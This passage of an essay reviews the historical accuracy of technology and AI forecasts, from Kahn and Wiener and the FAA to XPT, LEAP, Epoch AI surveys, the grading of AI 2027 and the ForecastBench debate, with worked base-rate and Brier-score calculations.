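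The US Federal Aviation Administration's forecasts of demand for rocket launches offer partial evidence. The agency licenses commercial launches and also has a legal duty to encourage the industry. New Space Economy's *FAA's Problem of Overestimated Launch Demand Forecasts* (2026) describes the agency's forecasting record from 1995 to 2017. It says this double role could plausibly have made the forecasts optimistic, but doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated on purpose.

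The closest comparison for AI comes from AI Impacts, which grouped predictions by who made them. People working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They had more to gain from predicting early dates, but the difference could also arise because people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to work on it.

Forecasters may also grade their own work too generously. The futurist Hines scored himself and his colleagues at about 67%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 115 of his 147 predictions were correct, or 78%. A more generous count adds another 12, which gives the often-repeated figure of 86%. An outside panel gave Kahn and Wiener about 45%, but for different predictions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to lenient grading.

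The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made it harder for himself to cheat when grading his own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050, and promised to grade them every year. In his first review, *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), he left the original post unedited, including its typing errors, and put his updates in a separate column.

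### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Wilbur was building the aeroplane himself, so having a stake in a technology doesn't always make someone optimistic about it.

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be extremely hard for computers, because nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows. Six years later, Google revealed that its experimental cars had driven themselves about 140,000 miles, with people aboard to take over. Levy and Murnane were right about the rules but hadn't allowed for machines that learn from examples. Forecasters have also underestimated recent progress on AI tests.

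Mullins concludes that long-range forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late. In the case of the 1964 expert panel, the events that did happen came about six years sooner than predicted, on average. But she could measure errors in timing only for events that had happened, which were 236 of the 423 in her main analysis. If half of those came late and we add the 187 that never happened, up to 72% of the forecasts were too optimistic about the date:

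$$\frac{118 + 187}{423} \approx 0.72$$

The true figure is lower, because some events arrived exactly on time and some failed forecasts predicted no change. Forecasts still probably erred toward optimism more often than the balanced result suggests.

The evidence also misses cases where people expected too little. Kott and Perconti checked technologies that forecasters had named and didn't count the ones that nobody had foreseen. They call this a profound limitation, because a country can suffer as much from a weapon it never imagined as from one it expected that never arrives. The statistics also leave out people who expected little and wrote nothing down.

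### One claim and three reference classes

Suppose somebody claims that most diseases will be curable within ten years. We could count the claim as true if, by then, at least six of the ten diseases that now kill the most people have reliable cures. It would be true even if some patients couldn't afford those cures, because the claim is about what medicine can do.

If we treat the claim about AI-driven medicine as a computing forecast, our starting estimate should be below the 80% suggested by Kahn and Wiener's record, because they allowed 33 years rather than ten. If we treat it as an ordinary long-range technology forecast, Mullins' hit rate gives 37%.

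A third class consists of campaigns to end a disease by a set date:

- In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified effort to eradicate smallpox within ten years. The last natural case was in 1977.
- In 1988 governments aimed to eradicate polio by 2000, and missed.
- In 1991 they aimed to eradicate Guinea worm, a parasite, by 1995, and missed.
- In 2003 the head of the US National Cancer Institute set a goal of ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015, and missed.

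One success in four gives a base rate of 25%. These were targets, which tend to be more ambitious than forecasts, and ending a disease takes more than having a cure. The list is also very short, and someone else could easily draw up a different one.

Each campaign concerned one disease or group of diseases, while the claim needs six cures out of ten. If each disease has a 25% chance and the chances are independent, the probability of at least six is

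$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.25^k\, 0.75^{10-k} \approx 0.02$$

or 2%. If a single advance in AI would cure either all of them or none, the probability stays at 25%. Amodei's argument is that AI would speed up biology as a whole, so anyone it persuades should lean toward the higher figure.

A base rate is only where the reasoning starts. Suppose we then see some impressive AI-designed drugs, and judge that results this good are three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The rule for updating is

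$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 3$$

| Reference class | Starting probability | After the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing forecasts | 80% | 92% |
| Long-range technology forecasts | 37% | 64% |
| Disease campaigns, all succeeding or failing together | 25% | 50% |
| Disease campaigns, each independent | 2% | 6% |

The choice of class matters more here than the evidence, because the same evidence leaves one person nearly certain and another very doubtful. The computing class is the hardest to defend because its good record came from steady trends in the performance and price of computers, and curing diseases has no equally steady trend. No more than 50% of Kahn and Wiener's health forecasts came true, even with 33 years to do so. A starting point between 2% and 25% seems more reasonable.

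### Whether AI has a reference class

Many people who expect rapid progress would reject all three classes. They argue that no earlier technology could do research, so the record shows only how fast human researchers work. If AI systems come to do the work of millions of tireless scientists, they say, the time it took to defeat smallpox is irrelevant. The National Academies also caution against relying only on historical data, though they say every forecasting method depends on it to some extent.

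A record of failure can also mislead. Every prediction that someone would fly an aeroplane by a date before 1903 failed, but someone flew one that year. Similarly, the failure of Simon's prediction shows that people have been too optimistic about human-level AI before, but not that it won't arrive by 2042.

The usual reply to the claim that AI is unprecedented is that important new technologies have always looked that way. Simon was also describing a machine unlike any before it, and its novelty didn't help him predict when it would arrive. Someone who ignores the past entirely still needs a starting probability, and will often base it on how convincing a forecast sounds.

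A better approach is to split the claim into steps and look for a reference class for each. No good reference class exists for how quickly AI could invent a cancer drug. But thousands of drugs have been through patient recruitment, trials and approval, so we have a great deal of evidence about how long those steps take. Those records apply to AI-designed drugs until someone changes the process. If AI-designed drugs start getting through trials and approval in one year instead of seven or eight, forecasters should stop using the old records.

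## How accurate AI experts and forecasters have been

Kahn and Wiener had never seen a modern AI system, so their record is only an indirect guide to how well people can forecast AI today. Since 2022, enough forecasting questions about AI have reached their deadlines that we can check some of today's forecasters directly.

### Political experts and tournament forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that they did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites this result as a reason to doubt AI experts too, but also gives a reason for some confidence in them. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and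 solar energy has been impressively regular, as have some trends in AI, and experts could use those trends in their forecasts. Non-experts could extrapolate the same trends, though, which roughly fits Tetlock's finding.

Tetlock later helped run the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they make up about 1.5% of a group that had already volunteered out of interest. Their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for ordinary participants' combined forecasts. Most questions were settled within about a year, and the organisers chose events that anyone could verify.

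### The first results from XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 had 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI results that surprised nearly everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what then happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
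|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the squared error was about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible score. The experts did better on all four questions, but the results still surprised them badly.

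Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. For example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. Expecting little change seems to have made the superforecasters less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate.

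Experts aren't always more accurate than other forecasters about AI, either. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They guessed too low, and did so again in his next contest. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts guessed even lower.

Both XPT groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual couldn't beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Tetlock's 2005 result therefore held up quite well, even with participants whom the organisers had selected for accuracy.

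The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the errors probably come from the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected.

### Forecasts from LEAP and ESPAI

Some more recent forecasters were also surprised, though they had less excuse. In a survey by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. Just after the survey, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The set contained only 15 problems, so the forecast was equivalent to solving about two and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note under the Forecasting Research Institute's post, earlier models had together solved three of the 15, though none had solved more than one.

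LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. In spring 2026, panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. This was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median forecast. METR's November update puts the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week, so the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were very probably too low as well.

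The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is harder to score. In 2016 its respondents expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. AI probably passed the first two milestones early, since chatbots were writing passable school essays by the end of 2022. But AI Impacts, which runs the survey, doesn't announce when a milestone has been met. It kept all the 2016 tasks in later rounds, whether or not its researchers thought AI could already do them. The probability curves it fits to the answers also start at zero on the day of the survey, so even a task AI can already do gets a future date.

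Grace and colleagues also ask what a leading lab could do if it tried. If no lab has tried to build a laundry-folding robot, for example, the lack of one doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model. Agents that finish week-long software tasks can very probably do both already. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of events should happen before the dates they gave even odds, so these early arrivals don't necessarily mean the respondents were mistaken. An independent judge could assess all 39 tasks in the survey and count how many came early, though tasks that depend on the same advances would tend to come early or late together.

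### Test scores, revenue and public concern

At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of the year. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
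|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (a human expert baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
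| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. This doesn't fit well with the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than the others, but weren't more accurate.

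The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the tests. Many underestimated revenue growth, assuming that revenue would double or triple in a year when it grew almost fivefold. Some expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public, but by the end of 2025 they mostly hadn't.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score is

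$$\frac{0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.70^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

which is slightly worse than saying 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect, but useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Revenue counts against this view, because customers were paying far more than even these enthusiasts had predicted. Revenue doesn't directly measure usefulness, though, since a company can buy AI tools for a year before learning whether they make its staff more productive. None of these forecasts tests the economists' predictions about growth and employment, which mostly concern 2030 and later.

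Some people who predicted dramatic breakthroughs in 2025 were wrong. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 that AI would match him at proving theorems by the end of the year. *2025 in AI predictions* marks both predictions as false.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record of year-ahead forecasts. Its own graders counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Like most of the older technology forecasts, these were made without probabilities, so the hit rate is hard to judge.

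### Grading AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo had a good record before he helped write *AI 2027*. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI in a blog post. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right, though American limits on chip exports came earlier than he expected and a wave of AI propaganda did not appear. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. People also remember the 2021 post because it proved largely accurate, so on its own it is weak evidence of skill.

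*AI 2027* gave figures that can be checked against what happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each prediction by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If something was predicted to take two months and took four, progress was half as fast as predicted. Overall, the paper put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

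AI 2027's predictions for 2025 varied in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October 2025, not in June as predicted. Progress on the 80% time horizon was slightly faster than a central projection from AI 2027's model, but only 66% as fast as on its published chart, which contained an error.

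The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the 65% was calculated by averaging within each category first, then across categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%.

To turn a pace into a date, divide the scenario's waiting time by it. The scenario reached the start of 2027 about 21 months after publication, and at 65% speed that takes

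$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months,}$$

so the events of January 2027 would happen in December 2027. The takeoff to superintelligence, which the scenario fits into 2027, would then last until mid-2029. The authors expected somewhat later dates than these, because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

Six months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace higher, at roughly 70–90%. AI had advanced quickly in those months, but they had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Their largest numerical miss was public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. Another miss was a passage in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, since they now think a merger would have made the news by then.

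The assessment changed again in November. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this estimate would put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario.

METR's estimate is very uncertain, and its researchers wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. At 1.3, AI alone would have raised the pace by

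$$0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$$

or about a quarter. In *AI 2027* a research multiplier of 1.5 does the same at the start of 2026, because it applies to only half of progress. So the bottom of METR's range would put reality more than six months behind the scenario.

Outsiders can't narrow this range. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the most important evidence to protect its trade secrets. A sceptic complained that METR's report "is missing too much". The in-house data that Naam uses against *AI 2027* don't settle the matter either, because he and *AI 2027* are measuring different things and both could be right. For example, AI might greatly speed up a company's research by doing thousands of short tasks while still failing at most long ones.

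### Why good short-range forecasts don't settle the long-range dispute

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 1%. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores on the question are

$$0.05^2 = 0.0025 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.01^2 = 0.0001.$$

The second forecaster scores better, but by so little that we learn almost nothing about which one was right. Someone who started out thinking them equally likely to be right should now favour the second by 51% to 49%. Becoming 95% sure would take about 72 independent questions of this kind, all without a catastrophe, and we have only one world to observe. A third forecaster who said 0% would beat them both, because 0% gets the best score whenever no catastrophe has happened, however reckless that forecast was.

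The obvious alternative is to find out who is good at short-range questions and trust those people about 2100. That argument needs four premises:

- Some people are consistently more accurate than others about the near future.
- Those people are also more accurate about AI.
- They remain more accurate when the forecast covers decades.
- Their views on long-range risk differ from those of less accurate people.

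The tournaments give good evidence that individuals differ in accuracy. But in the XPT, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. That gap could easily be due to chance, so it gives no reason to prefer either superforecasters or experts.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who forecast well in general also forecast AI well. Superforecasters did worse than experts on XPT's four AI questions, but they may have learned from it. On LEAP in 2026, they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years sooner than the experts did, and recent progress suggests that even 2028 was too late.

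Nobody has properly tested whether superforecasters' skill extends to forecasts decades ahead. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right and near-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Hadshar also cautions that there is limited evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over long periods or about events unlike those in the past. Arguably, their good habits, such as starting from a base rate, should help over any period, but people disagree about whether AI has a useful base rate.

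The last premise fails even if we accept the other three. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate forecasters didn't side with either the worried or the unworried. A real link may exist that 38 questions were too few to reveal, because luck in the accuracy scores weakens any measured correlation. If half of the variation in those scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.30 would measure about 0.21.

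More XPT forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, the experts will have been closer, but still badly wrong.

### Methods that improve forecasts

The best-supported method is to combine many people's forecasts. In XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

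Averaging removes the errors that differ between people but leaves the ones they share. If forecasts are all too low by $b$ on average, and individual forecasts scatter around that average with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ independent forecasts is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose a group's forecasts of a test score are 20 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A typical forecast is off by about 25 points. Averaging 100 people's forecasts reduces the error to just over 20 points, and adding a million more people would hardly help. In 2022 nearly everybody expected too little from language models, so the group's forecast was also too low.

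Training makes forecasters slightly more accurate. Welton Chang and co-authors reported in 2016 that a short course in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy in Tetlock's tournaments by 6–11%, as measured by Brier scores. The questions were political and short-range, so the benefit for a question about 2100 is unknown.

Conditional questions, such as LEAP's about slow and rapid progress, make disagreements clearer, but the organisers can score only the forecasts whose condition comes true. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, nobody can check the experts' forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress.

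XPT's organisers tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers, much as LEAP's disputed question about 2030 did. Under this method, someone who noticed a danger that the others had missed would score best by keeping quiet about it.

Forecasters can check early indicators in the meantime. The AI Futures Project tracks coding speed, revenue and time horizons to estimate when AI could replace a company's human programmers. In August 2026 all three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the same few people had chosen the assumptions behind all three, and they admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

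Their forecasts soon changed a lot. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 AI would be good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team. By 10 November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Changing their minds was reasonable if they trusted METR's estimate, but it shows that their agreement in August was weak evidence that they were right.

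### The dispute over "bullish" superforecasters

Forecasters' answers can also mislead readers who see only the dates. In early 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post that February, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

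Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), pointing out that many of the superforecasters who gave early dates had also written that an AI win wouldn't mean much. The human score to beat came from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgment does.

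Some superforecasters also thought that an AI would eventually pass by luck, because the institute tests several systems every two weeks. If each attempt had a 2% chance of beating the mark by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would do so is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%.

Good Judgment has an obvious interest in showing that people still forecast better than machines, but its complaint is fair. The institute's full report included these doubts, while the blog post said only that the achievement's significance "is debated". Still, the dates were accurate, and someone who expects AI to pass a test by 2028 is bullish about AI's chances on it, even if she thinks the test is a poor one.

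The earliest of the three dates now looks too late. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute says one model did so in July 2026. Around the same time, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated from separate data that the best professional forecasters were still about six months ahead, though a few were no longer sure they could beat the AI models.
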